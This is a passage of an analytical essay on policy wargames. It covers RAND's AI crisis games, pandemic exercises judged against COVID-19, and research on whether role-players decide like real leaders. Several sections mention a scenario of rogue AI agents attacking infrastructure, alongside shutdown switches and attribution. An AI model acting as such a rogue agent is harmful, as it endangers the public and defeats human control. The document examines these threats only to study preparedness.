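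The officials also wanted independent technical experts to evaluate AI models, since they had to rely on the developer's own assessment. The script influenced this result more, because it gave them no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves. A government can check whether it has the same problem by asking its own agencies to evaluate a real model.

### Tsunami and the road to AGI

A Day After game starts after something has gone wrong. *Tsunami*, another RAND game, follows states as they develop AGI and introduce it into their societies. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes players as national leaders who face economic, military and cultural problems as the technology advances. The game is about how AGI might change relations between states and how leaders might make decisions along the way.

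In Two Moonshots, China's $200 billion programme is part of the briefing, so players can only react to it. In a game that follows several states over time, one state's programme can alarm another, whose response then affects the first. A government can also spend on AI early and lack money for something else later. Runs of such a game are harder to compare, however, because different runs may reach different crises, a problem RAND's nuclear researchers foresaw when they rejected two-sided play.

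RAND presents the lessons as being about how nations might behave, and says that the game only begins to illuminate the dynamics of AGI. That caution is justified because, as with *Intelligence Rising*, the course of the game depends on rules about how fast AI advances and how much it helps each state. Tsunami is better suited to studying how a crisis might arise, and a Day After game to studying what a committee would ask for after the crisis had begun.

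### Who asked, and who took the notes

In Robot Insurgency, current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. The last run had 11 of the 17 officials and no analysts. The third run had one current or former official and 11 analysts, 9 of them junior.

These differences are large enough to make comparing the groups' requests useful. If the officials and the mostly junior analysts asked for the same things, the requests probably don't depend much on government experience. The needs could be obvious to everyone, or the scenario could lead any group to them. If only the officials asked for something, they may have drawn on knowledge that the analysts lacked. For many of the requests, Smith and colleagues report how many runs included them but not which runs, so readers can't make this comparison. RAND could publish that information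 without naming any player.

Players also had little time to speak. With an average of 12.5 players in a two-hour session, each would have had less than ten minutes, even if nobody gave a briefing. In that time, a player could name a capability but hardly examine how it would work.

The note-takers recorded both what players asked for and what their discussion implied would be useful. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then compared the notes and decided which issues, capabilities and playbooks had mattered. This is a reasonable way to summarise a discussion, but the needs that analysts infer are partly their own ideas. If players say they don't know which power stations are vulnerable, one analyst might record a need for a national inventory, while another might record a need for better contact with power companies. Smith and colleagues report no test of whether analysts working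 separately would produce the same list.

For the 26 games on economic disruption, RAND used a standard template for the notes and a secure internal AI tool to synthesise them, then reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. Reviewers can check each sentence of the summary against the notes fairly easily, but they would find it harder to notice the omission of a point that one player made once, like the remark about compromised communications in Robot Insurgency. RAND could test the tool by having people summarise a few sessions without seeing its output, then comparing the two versions.

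### From a request to a recommendation

When players say they lacked a capability, it takes more evidence to justify recommending that governments build it. Somebody has to show that real officials would want it too, that the government doesn't already have it, that it would work during the crisis, and that it is worth more than other uses of the money. The games provide direct evidence only that players asked for the capability. They also provide some evidence about what real officials would want, and that evidence is better when the players are officials.

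Players can be wrong about whether the government already has a capability. A cabinet member in the scenario may not know that some agency already has a plan, and an analyst playing that role is even less likely to know. But a plan that senior officials have never heard of may not help them much in the first two hours.

Judging whether a capability would work is harder. Nobody in Robot Insurgency attacked the shutdown switches that players wanted in robots and vehicles. An attacker who gained control of such a switch could stop ambulances and delivery trucks across a city, so the switch could make the next attack worse. Some players saw part of this problem and said that the switches would have to be physically built into the machines in case the software was compromised. In two runs, groups that considered how to introduce switches beforehand also raised concerns about security and civil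 rights.

The need for attribution is better supported because players explained which decision it would change. Its value still depends on what other responses are available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China and a rogue AI are equally likely culprits. The right response limits the damage to 20 and the wrong one lets it reach 100, so choosing without information leads to expected damage of 60. Perfect attribution would reduce this by 40, to 20. Now suppose that a third response, such as isolating data centres and defending networks, limits the damage to 45 whoever is responsible. Perfect attribution then reduces expected damage by only 25. If attribution is right four times out of five, acting on it leads to expected damage of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36, which is only 9 less than with the third response.

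A government might therefore do better to spend its money on defences that work against any attacker. The players mentioned both options but had no estimates of cost or probability to help them choose.

The scenario also withheld the attacker's identity, and the organisers asked players about attribution. All four groups were therefore very likely to raise it, and the fact that they did is weak evidence of its importance. The players themselves added the reasoning about China, which shows why a mistaken attribution could do so much harm. The scenario likewise mentioned the possibility of shutting down digital systems before any player proposed it.

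RAND's 1995 exercises show more clearly how an idea supplied by the organisers can end up in a game's recommendations. The idea was a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a set of systems, laws and incentives that would keep the country functioning during a sophisticated attack. Participants found it very attractive but were unsure how to achieve it, and Molander and colleagues recommended an early study of its feasibility. That recommendation was sensible, but the participants were reacting to a proposal they had been given, so their enthusiasm is weaker evidence for the idea than if several groups had invented it themselves.

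The form of the notes has a similar effect on the modern games. An organiser who collects missing capabilities and playbooks will end up with a list of them. The headings would not easily fit a conclusion that existing plans were adequate, or that companies shouldn't connect so many machines to networks. Politics may also contribute to the pattern, because divided committees can often agree to ask for more analysis. The Two Moonshots players disagreed about whether to race China or reach an understanding with it, but people on both sides could support a better way of assessing claims about AGI.

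Smith and colleagues are mostly careful. They call their report an initial view, say that its list of capabilities is not exhaustive, and describe the items as potential areas for research and investment. RAND is more direct in the 2026 reports, telling policymakers to develop emergency fiscal tools that they can activate when job losses cross a threshold, and to test universal basic income, shorter working weeks and national service before a crisis. It also recommends workforce retraining and stronger coordination with allies. Some of these policies may be excellent, but the long record of evaluations of retraining programmes is much better evidence of whether retraining works than seven discussions about a Chinese influence campaign.

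Players in all four Robot Insurgency runs wanted a back channel to China for AI emergencies. This request needs less additional evidence than some others because a back channel would cost little compared with replacing infrastructure, and diplomats could set it up without knowing the probability of a robot insurgency. They would still have to judge whether China would use it honestly.

RAND plans to test its recommendations by changing the game. In future runs, players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or the government may have already invested in protecting infrastructure. Other players may critique a finished playbook. Telling a randomly chosen half of the groups who attacked would be especially informative. If players who know this still disagree about what to do, then uncertainty about the attacker was not the main reason for their disagreement.

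Such a comparison would show how a capability changes recommendations, but not whether it reduces harm, because the script continues regardless of what players recommend. To test that, RAND would have to adjudicate the response, perhaps with a separate team trying to defeat it. An easier change would be to put prices on the capabilities and give players a fixed budget in the "day before" step. A group that could afford only two items on the Robot Insurgency list would have to decide whether it wanted the shutdown switches more than a working telephone line.

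## Pandemic exercises compared with real outbreaks

The warnings from pandemic exercises can be checked against a real event, unlike RAND's list of missing capabilities for responding to an attack by rogue AI agents. COVID-19 arrived a few years after several large exercises and about two months after the last. By then the organisers had said what they expected to fail and what governments should do about it. Most of these exercises used a scripted epidemic, though, so a correct warning may have come from the players, the script or the organisers' existing beliefs.

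### Dark Winter

In the 2001 smallpox exercise Dark Winter, senior figures acted as the US National Security Council for two days, with Sam Nunn as president. The script, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), sets three meetings on 9, 15 and 22 December 2002. At the first, Iraqi troops are near the Kuwaiti border and doctors have confirmed 20 smallpox cases in Oklahoma City. The government has 12 million doses of vaccine. Vaccinating only patients' contacts and key staff would leave 8.9 million doses, while vaccinating everyone in the three affected cities and sending doses to every state would leave 1.4 million.

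By the second meeting, 2,000 people are ill and 1.25 million doses of vaccine remain. Texas closes its border with Oklahoma, whose real governor, Frank Keating, is playing himself. By the third meeting, there are 16,000 cases in 25 states and no vaccine is left. The script has one set of case counts for each date, with no alternatives for different decisions, so the players apparently could not slow the epidemic.

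*In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (CIDRAP News, 2002) summarises the organisers' account of Dark Winter, in which the nation was poorly prepared and federal and state officials disagreed about how to contain the disease. But the shortage in the American stockpile was already public information, and the Texas border closure was in the script, so Dark Winter was closer to a teaching game than to an experiment. Lakoff's *Unprepared* describes it as part of an effort by biodefence advocates to convince officials that the threat was serious.

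### How one number produced three million cases

At the third meeting, an adviser shows the president a projection that starts with the 3,000 people the attackers infected directly. Cases reach 30,000 by 3 January, 300,000 by 20 January and three million by 6 February, with a million deaths. The chart has a note describing these numbers as "highly speculative".

The projected number of cases grows tenfold with each generation of infection. If each patient infects *R* others on average, 3,000 initial cases lead to 3,000 × *R*³ cases three generations later. Halving *R* would therefore divide the result by eight, whereas halving the number of people infected in the attack would only halve it.

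J. Michael Lane, who directed the smallpox eradication programme at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), thought 10 infections per patient was far too high. He said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two or three people, usually after prolonged contact. He also called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would effectively isolate the sick. Meltzer, Damon and colleagues used a rate of 3 in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (2001) and described even that as higher than most historical averages. They reviewed past outbreaks in *Appendix I* (2001) and judged 2 the most accurate of the three rates they had modelled.

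The table starts from Dark Winter's 3,000 cases and shows the new cases in each later generation.

| People infected by each patient | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Dark Winter) | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 75,000 | 375,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| 13, then 0.2 (Yugoslavia, 1972) | 39,000 | 7,800 | 1,560 |

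The last row is there because the exercise's assumptions about the disease came largely from an outbreak in Yugoslavia, according to *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006). In that outbreak, 11 patients infected 140 people, or about 13 each. One patient, who spent time in three hospitals, infected 38. But those 140 people infected only 23 others, or about 0.2 each, and the outbreak ended after the authorities vaccinated 18 million people. Dark Winter's projection resembles the first step of that outbreak repeated three times. The initial speed of the spread in Yugoslavia was extreme, but the slowdown was typical. *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks* estimates that control measures in Europe between 1958 and 1973 cut transmission by about 75 percent after the first cases.

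The organisers could reply that their fictional United States had run out of vaccine, but health workers could still have isolated patients. In the model by Meltzer and colleagues, isolation alone can stop an outbreak that starts with 100 infected people and has a transmission rate of 3. If health workers isolate half of the people with visible symptoms each day, starting 30 days after the attack, the outbreak ends at about 2,300 cases. The researchers warned that such a strict quarantine might be impossible to enforce.

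The critics' low figures also have a weakness, because they partly measure how well control worked. Every outbreak in the historical review ended, usually after health workers had isolated patients and vaccinated people around them. The figures also come largely from populations with much more immunity than Americans had in 2001. A rough estimate of *R* for a population with no immunity comes from the share of people that vaccinators must protect to eradicate the disease, which is 1 − 1/*R*. *Appendix I* cites an estimate of 70 to 80 percent for smallpox, which gives an *R* of 3.3 to 5, but says it is unclear how that percentage was calculated. *Rethinking Smallpox* (Weiss, Weiss et al., 2004) argues that policymakers had underrated what a competent attacker could do, perhaps with an engineered virus.

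A figure between 2 and 5 therefore seems much easier to defend than 10. It would still produce tens or hundreds of thousands of cases in the third generation, enough for a national emergency. But the difference matters for policy. Lane wanted to vaccinate about 40,000 first responders in advance and then the contacts of patients, while the American government was planning to vaccinate up to 10.5 million people.

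Some of Dark Winter's lessons don't depend on how many people each case was assumed to infect. Every case at the first two meetings came directly from the attack, so the shortage of doses and the closed Texas border arose before person-to-person spread mattered. The players' sense of urgency did depend on that number, because an adviser told them on the first evening that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others.

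In January 2005, several institutes held Atlantic Storm, in which players represented transatlantic leaders after smallpox attacks on several cities. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022), the organisers chose a rate of 3 for the first step of transmission. This was less than a third of Dark Winter's rate, but Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* still reported conflict over scarce vaccine as the main finding. The comparison is rough because the two exercises differed in many other ways. The organisers had also prepared a final video about the epidemic's course, based on guesses about what the players would decide. The UPMC Center for Biosecurity's *Assumptions* (2005) acknowledges that the players may have decided differently.

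### Four exercises before COVID-19

In October 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. More than 900 people from ministries, the health service, prisons and local emergency bodies took part over three days. The scenario began several weeks into the outbreak, when hospitals were already struggling. The report concluded that Britain's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. One concern was that care homes might not be able to cope with a plan to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care.

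Clade X, an exercise held in Washington in May 2018, simulated a pandemic caused by an engineered virus. Ten players prominent in national security or epidemic response acted as American leaders in a day of simulated National Security Council meetings, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018). Indiana Public Media's *The Lessons Of A Pandemic Simulation* describes the virus's fictional makers as a group that wanted to reduce the world's population to pre-industrial levels. The virus was a form of parainfluenza, which ordinary flu vaccine does not prevent. Global Health NOW's *Clade X* (2018) recounts that in the scenario, German authorities quickly isolate the sick while Venezuelan authorities deny the outbreak. After 20 simulated months, 150 million people are dead.

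When play ended, the organisers presented six policy goals, including the ability to produce vaccines and drugs for new pathogens within months. *Clade X Policy Statements* (2018), which makes the detailed case for faster vaccines and drugs, is labelled as background material that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security prepared for the exercise. These proposals came from the organisers rather than the players, as did the "minimum essential information infrastructure" in RAND's 1995 exercises.

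Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran the Crimson Contagion exercise with other federal agencies, twelve states and dozens of hospitals. In the scenario, tourists bring a new influenza virus home from China, 110 million Americans fall ill and 586,000 die. In October, a draft report described confusion about which agency was in charge, too little money, and supply chains unable to provide enough protective equipment.

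The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security organised Event 201 in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. In the scenario, a coronavirus similar to the one that causes SARS spreads from Brazilian pig farms to every country and kills 65 million people in 18 months. The players, who were current and former leaders from business, government and public health, had to recommend ways to limit the economic and social damage. *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap* (Pearce, 2019) quotes Eric Toner, who directed the exercise, on the case for acting early: "Once you're in the midst of a severe pandemic, your options are very limited."

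### What COVID-19 confirmed and what it didn't

Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* credits Event 201 with accurately anticipating overwhelmed health facilities, disrupted supply lines and economic collapse. Some of the exercise's other assumptions were less accurate.

| Subject | In the exercises | In COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Crimson Contagion: not enough, and hard to make more | Hospitals in many countries ran short |
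| Care homes | Cygnus: might not cope with patients from hospitals | English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes in a month |
| Who is in charge | Crimson Contagion: federal agencies and states unsure | American states competed with each other for supplies |
| Vaccine | Event 201: none in the first year | Regulators authorised the first ones in December 2020 |
| Mass testing and lockdowns | Cygnus: hardly considered | Among the main measures of 2020 |
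| Deaths | Event 201: 65 million in 18 months | About 15 million more deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate |

Some of these matches deserve more credit than others. Confusion about who is in charge has come up in exercises since Dark Winter and occurs in most large disasters, so an organiser who warns of it will nearly always be right. The worry in Cygnus about care homes was much more specific, covering a particular plan, where it would fail and whom the failure would hurt. Ministers could have acted on it without knowing which virus was coming.

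The number of deaths is a poor test of Event 201, because Toner called the model "relatively crude" and said it was meant only to start a discussion. The assumption that no vaccine could arrive for a year is a fairer test, because it gave players less reason to discuss buying doses early, building factories before trials end or persuading people to accept a new vaccine. All three became major questions in 2020.

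Clade X's organisers wrote in 2018 that the technology to make vaccines much faster already existed but needed more public money. In 2020 companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year, helped by earlier research and huge emergency spending. That supports the organisers' view of the technology, but it would be hard to show that Clade X contributed to the result.

### A wrong game or an ignored one

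A game held before a disaster sometimes prepared people for a different problem, even though people may say afterwards that the government ignored its lessons. One way to tell is to ask which failures would have remained if a government had carried out every recommendation from the game by January 2020.

Some of the worst failures in Britain's response to Covid-19 would have happened even if the government had completed all 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus. Its planners assumed an influenza virus that would spread too fast to stop, so they concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. Completing the lessons would not have given the government a large system for testing people and tracing their contacts, or a plan for closing much of the country. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

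In some accounts, Exercise Cygnus, the UK's 2016 pandemic flu exercise, tested the right problems but the government largely ignored the results. When COVID-19 arrived, officials had fully implemented only some of the exercise's 22 lessons, partly because preparations for a no-deal Brexit had taken staff away from pandemic planning. They had had more than three years to work out how care homes would manage. The government didn't publish the report until October 2020, so care providers and outside scientists had little chance to press ministers to finish the work.

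The draft report on Crimson Contagion, one of the 2019 exercises, came out about three months before the first American COVID-19 case, which was not enough time to build a domestic mask industry. But the exercise repeated a warning about shortages of protective equipment that governments had ignored for years. The script for Dark Winter, held 18 years earlier, includes a briefing in which special masks, gloves and gowns are "in short supply".

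Nautilus says that governments, international organisations and businesses mostly ignored Event 201's seven recommendations, like those of earlier reports. This criticism is a little unfair in Event 201's case, because the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) published the recommendations on 17 January 2020, when the virus was already spreading in Wuhan. Following all seven might also have been unwise. One was to keep travel and trade going during a severe pandemic, yet New Zealand and Taiwan kept the virus largely out for more than a year with strict border controls. Other countries closed their borders too late to gain much and still bore the economic cost, so the advice may have been right for some places and wrong for others. Event 201 was about global trade and had business leaders among its players, so the costs of closure were likely to get a lot of weight.

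Clade X's organisers had 20 months to pursue their goals, one of which was to make the national security establishment better prepared for epidemics. Days before the exercise, the White House had dissolved the National Security Council's separate team for global health security and moved its work to other units. The Center later ran a version for a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* lists three members of Congress and two senior administration officials among the players. The right people therefore heard the message, at least in that session, but that doesn't mean they had the money, staff and authority to act on it.

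### Engineered pathogens after Clade X

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, began holding exercises with the Munich Security Conference in 2019. The first was about engineered plague. In the third, held online in March 2021, 19 senior leaders and experts considered a monkeypox virus that terrorists had engineered to resist existing vaccines. In the scenario, the virus first appears in the fictional country of Brinia in May 2022 and kills 271 million people in about 18 months.

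Two other fictional countries take different approaches. One acts early and strictly, while the other tries to keep its economy open and does much worse. The organisers wrote both outcomes, so the contrast helps explain their advice but isn't evidence for it. They recommended better early warning, national plans that start on agreed triggers without waiting for certainty, and an international body to make biological research safer. NTI could act on the last recommendation without waiting for governments, and it helped to create such a body, which started work in 2024.

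RAND's Viral Uplift exercises of 2025 and 2026 brought AI into this kind of scenario. Dark Winter's critics could challenge its projection because the organisers had shown the players a number that epidemiologists could compare with past outbreaks. For AI-assisted biology, the important numbers would include how much an AI system raises an attacker's chance of success, and there is no historical record to check that against. If an attacker without AI succeeds one time in a thousand, a system that doubles that chance calls for very different spending from one that multiplies it by 50. Holding more sessions can't show which figure is right, but organisers could give some groups the low figure and others the high one. A recommendation that both sets of groups make, such as better biological surveillance, would be safer to act on than one that appears only with the high figure.

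### Why people mistake exercises for plans

In January 2020 people began to claim online that Event 201 had predicted the new coronavirus, or that its sponsors had planned the pandemic. Snopes' *Did Health Experts ‘Predict’ New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* examined the claim that experts had forecast 65 million deaths. The organisers responded on 24 January in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020). They said that they had modelled a fictional virus, that they had explicitly stated at the time that it was not a prediction, and that the inputs for the fictional virus were not similar to those of the real one.

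The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2019) had also announced the exercise publicly in August, two months ahead, and invited the public to watch it live. It held the exercise because the world was having about 200 epidemic events a year. A coronavirus was an obvious choice, since SARS had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003 and the related MERS virus had been infecting people since 2012. The same history that led experts to choose a coronavirus also made a coronavirus pandemic likely, so the match between the exercise and the real outbreak needs no plot to explain it and was not pure luck.

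NTI's fictional monkeypox outbreak began in May 2022, the same month that doctors in several countries found the virus spreading. NTI replied that its scenario was fictional and that experts had long known about the risk from monkeypox. The real outbreak was also very different from the scenario. The virus showed no sign of engineering, existing vaccines helped control it, and there were fewer than 100,000 confirmed cases and fewer than 200 deaths in the first year.

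Such matches are to be expected by chance. If organisers choose at random among 20 plausible pathogens and hold 20 public exercises in any two years, and one of those pathogens then causes an outbreak that makes the news, the chance that at least one recent exercise used it is 1 − (19/20)²⁰, or about 64 percent. If each scenario also begins in a random month of the next two years, a single exercise has one chance in 480 of matching both the pathogen and the month, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 4 percent. Over ten such outbreaks, the chance of at least one match on both rises to about 34 percent.

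Organisers invent the inputs to an exercise, but they prefer the pathogens that worry experts most, which makes a match with a real outbreak more likely. People also notice many other kinds of match, such as the country where an outbreak starts or the number of deaths, and they rarely mention the exercises that match nothing. For example, no real outbreak has matched the engineered plague in NTI's 2019 exercise.

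## Do players decide as real leaders would?

COVID-19 tested what the organisers of pandemic exercises had assumed about masks, care homes and vaccines. It was a poorer test of the players' decisions, because most of the scripts continued regardless of what the players chose. Yet people who apply a game's results to a real government or company usually assume that its leaders would decide much as the players did. This assumption concerns the game's external validity, the degree to which its results hold for real actors. The Hoover Institution wants players to find a game believable enough to act as they would in real life, and to have the expertise and background of real decision-makers.

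Players differ from real leaders in at least six ways, and how to interpret a game's results depends partly on the direction in which each difference biases them. If a game's faults make players too aggressive, an attack may be a result of those faults, but restraint is stronger evidence than it seems that real leaders would also hold back.

### Six differences and their likely direction

People who reach the top of a government or company have spent years competing for the job. They are probably more ambitious and more sure of themselves than the students and analysts who usually play them, so these substitutes may be too cautious. Substitutes also know less about the job, though the gap can be smaller than it seems, because a real president may also be new to managing a nuclear crisis. Anderson (2022) argues in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* that senior American leaders, especially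 civilians, need to learn much more about how to manage one.

Rubel argues that players gamble because nobody will die, which suggests that games show too much risk-taking. But real leaders also have private stakes that encourage them to take risks. A chief executive who delays a product may lose a fortune, and a president who backs down may lose an election, while a player who does either loses nothing. Players are therefore likely to risk lives more readily than real leaders would, but also to give up money or office more readily.

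When a game compresses weeks into an afternoon, players usually err by committing too hastily. They favour whichever option somebody mentions first, and they have no night to reconsider. When the real decision would be very quick, players make the opposite error. A president warned of incoming missiles would have minutes to decide, so a team that discusses the warning for an hour is deliberating too long.

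A game's briefing is short, consistent and mostly true, and players know that everything in it is there for a reason. Real leaders have to find the important report among hundreds, some of them wrong. Players will therefore tend to recognise the problem sooner than real leaders would and trust their reading of it more.

Games make governments look faster and more coherent than they are, because players' orders are carried out automatically. A real order to send out a fleet passes through people who may object, delay, misunderstand or leak it. Games also lack some outside pressures, although organisers can supply a few. A Horse of Peas' *Pirates, yellowcake, and the press at Patterson* (2009) describes a university crisis game in which journalism students played the world's media and interviewed the other players during the game.

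The wish for an interesting game can lead players to act when real leaders would wait. People who have given up an afternoon to play don't want to spend it doing nothing, and few organisers want to write up a crisis in which little happened. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, say that games give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action.

On balance these differences seem to push players towards doing too much too quickly, but it is less clear by how much. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, compared the decisions and the escalation of violence in three RAND crisis games with those in real crises, but they offered observations and judgements rather than measurements. An organiser who knows only the direction of an error can consider it when deciding how much weight to give a result, but can't correct the result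 for it.

### Students who acted out real disputes

The best quantitative evidence on whether players decide like the people they represent comes from forecasting research by Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. They tested which forecasting method most often predicted the decisions that parties made in real past conflicts.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) reports the original experiment, which used six conflicts. According to Knowledge at Wharton, where Armstrong described the work for general readers, these were labour, commercial and civil disputes. Some participants read a description and chose the most likely decision from a list, without any special method. Twenty-one game theorists made 99 forecasts. University students took the roles of the parties and negotiated, and Green counted the decision they reached as a forecast, a method he calls "simulated interaction".

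Five of the six conflicts involved interaction between the parties, and the comparison of all three methods uses only those five. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) added three more conflicts. Armstrong had already reviewed similar tests on five situations in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*.

| Study | Conflicts | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Interacting role-players |
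|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's review | 5 | 16% of 172 forecasts right | – | 56% of 143 |
| Green, 2002 | 5 | 27% | 28% | 61% |
| Green, 2004 | 8, including the previous 5 | 32% of 357 | 31% of 102 | 62% of 105 |

Picking at random from the lists in the 2002 experiment would have been right about 28 percent of the time, so the game theorists' training seems to have hardly helped them with these conflicts. Role-players were right about twice as often, though they had no more expertise than the students who guessed.

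Structured analogies are another inexpensive method, and they need no players. People list similar past conflicts and how they ended, then use them to make a forecast. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, people who used this method were right 45 percent of the time, well below the rate for role-playing.

The 105 forecasts in the last row are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because they are repeated runs of only eight conflicts, about 13 runs each. A method that suits one pay dispute will score well in all 13 of its runs, so the sample for judging whether role-playing works in general is eight. Armstrong reports that in the 2002 experiment the advantage over game theory was consistent across situations. If the two methods were equally good, role-playing would come out ahead in all five interactive conflicts only one time in 32. The result is therefore unlikely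 to be luck, but five conflicts are too few to show how widely the advantage holds.

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published commentaries on the experiment. Armstrong's own, *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), argues that biases in the design had favoured game theory and that role-playing's true advantage was probably larger than Green had found. He also thought that the game theorists' lead over unaided judgement might not be real. They did better than the students across all six conflicts, but almost all of that lead came from the one conflict without interaction. On the other five, the game theorists scored 28 percent and the students 27 percent. Green's reply to the commentators, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), concludes that none of their concerns undermined his preference for role-playing.

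Armstrong worked with Green on this research, so he was not an outside judge. The experiment also compared game theorists with role-players, which is not quite the same as comparing the methods, because a game theorist who specialized in a particular industry might have done better. Every list of options also contained the real decision. In a live crisis, the outcome may be something nobody has thought to list, and then any method that picks from a list will get it wrong.

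### Why imagining the other side did not help

A simpler alternative would be to ask people to think from each party's position, which Green and Armstrong call role thinking. According to Avin and colleagues, this failed badly for both experts and novices, because working out how several people with different aims will react to one another is too hard for one person.

A small calculation illustrates why role-players can forecast a dispute better than game theorists. Suppose a dispute goes through four steps, each a response to the one before, and a clever observer predicts each step correctly three times out of four. The observer will get all four right 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent, of the time, which is close to how often the game theorists were right. Role-players don't have to predict anything, because they hear an insulting offer and react to it. If each reaction matches the real party's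 nine times out of ten, all four will match 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of the time. The 75 and 90 percent figures are invented, and the argument depends on people being better at reacting than at predicting reactions. The experiments suggest that they are, at least in disputes over pay and contracts.

Taking a side also changes a person's judgement without any effort. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people given identical data made significantly different forecasts depending on their role. Someone who tries to imagine both sides has to produce both biases at once.

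In RAND's Day After games on AI, everyone advises the same president and nobody plays China. When the Robot Insurgency groups discussed whether China would help to lock down networks, they were doing role thinking, the method that failed in the forecasting experiments. Their views on what the United States should ask for may still be sound, but their views on how China would answer deserve much less trust than those of a team that had to negotiate with another team.

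Green's thesis reports that neither expertise nor collaboration appeared to affect accuracy, although experts had expected experts to do better whichever method they used. This does not mean that anybody can play any role. Most students have some experience of bargaining over money and know what an unfair offer feels like, but none of them has had to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

### American officials in Cold War games

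For nuclear weapons there is better evidence about elites, because the US government kept records of the games its officials played. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) examined declassified records of Cold War games in which senior officials faced a possible nuclear war. He looked at whether players were willing to launch and how they explained their choices. Earlier surveys had cast doubt on whether ordinary Americans felt any strong prohibition on using the weapons, but as the Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons* points out in describing Pauly's work, the public doesn't make that decision.

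The players chose not to launch, partly because they feared provoking nuclear retaliation. They also worried about their reputations or thought that conventional weapons would work better.

Games tend to push people towards action, because launching an attack in a game is exciting and harms no one, so this restraint is fairly strong evidence. But the officials were playing in front of colleagues, which favoured restraint, since an officer or diplomat who argued for a nuclear attack might be remembered for it for the rest of their career. A real president would also care about reputation, but would weigh it against an enemy who was really attacking.

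Real leaders have shown restraint, as players do in the games. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, notes that history's answer to Pauly's question has been "an almost unqualified no", with Harry Truman as the exception. This is weaker evidence than it seems that players decide as leaders would, because anyone who forecast "no launch" would have been right in every crisis since 1945, whatever their reasons. Many games also start from situations much worse than any that a president since Truman has faced, and nobody knows how a president would act in them.

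The recorded reasons are more informative than the absence of launches because they suggest what might weaken restraint. If some players held back partly because conventional weapons would be enough, they might decide differently in a scenario where the conventional forces had already lost. An organiser could test this. The archive isn't enough to settle the question because the games differed in both scenario and players, and either might explain an unusual result.

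### SIGNAL and the problem of anonymous players

Experimental wargames are meant to remove that difficulty by giving many groups the same crisis with one thing changed. Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues proposed combining the method with modern computing in *Next-generation wargames* (2018). In their game, SIGNAL, three online players lead fictional countries, some of which have nuclear weapons. The researchers vary the arsenal to compare games in which players have low-yield nuclear weapons with games in which they have only larger ones.

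Reddie (2024) describes how his team builds such a game. They start with a research question and use it to decide what to vary, what to measure and what to hypothesize, before they borrow elements from ordinary wargames and test early versions. He calls the design choices hard and imperfect. They include how many players to have, whether to use real countries, how complex to make the game and whether the medium matters. A detailed crisis with real countries feels more realistic, but players bring their opinions about those countries, and the session becomes too long to repeat hundreds of times.

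Online play makes it cheap to collect many runs, but it makes players less like leaders in nearly every respect. One person at a keyboard has no cabinet and may launch a missile just to see the animation. The share of runs that end in nuclear war is therefore a poor guide to anything outside the game. The difference in results between the two arsenals may be a better guide.

Suppose 20 percent of players would launch nuclear weapons for fun, whether or not they have low-yield ones. Among the serious 80 percent, 5 percent launch without low-yield weapons and 10 percent launch with them. Nuclear use would then occur in 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24 percent of cases without low-yield weapons and 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 28 percent with them. Without low-yield weapons, the observed rate is almost five times the rate among serious players, but the 4-point gap between the two conditions is close to the true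 gap of 5 points. The comparison works only if the players who launch for fun are equally reckless under both conditions. It fails if a new type of weapon is also more fun to try.

### One nuclear crisis, 115 teams

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), the most fully reported experiment of this kind, had more suitable players. It examined how cyber weaknesses in nuclear command systems affect a crisis. Many scholars feared that a government whose command system was open to attack would strike first, before it lost the ability to strike.

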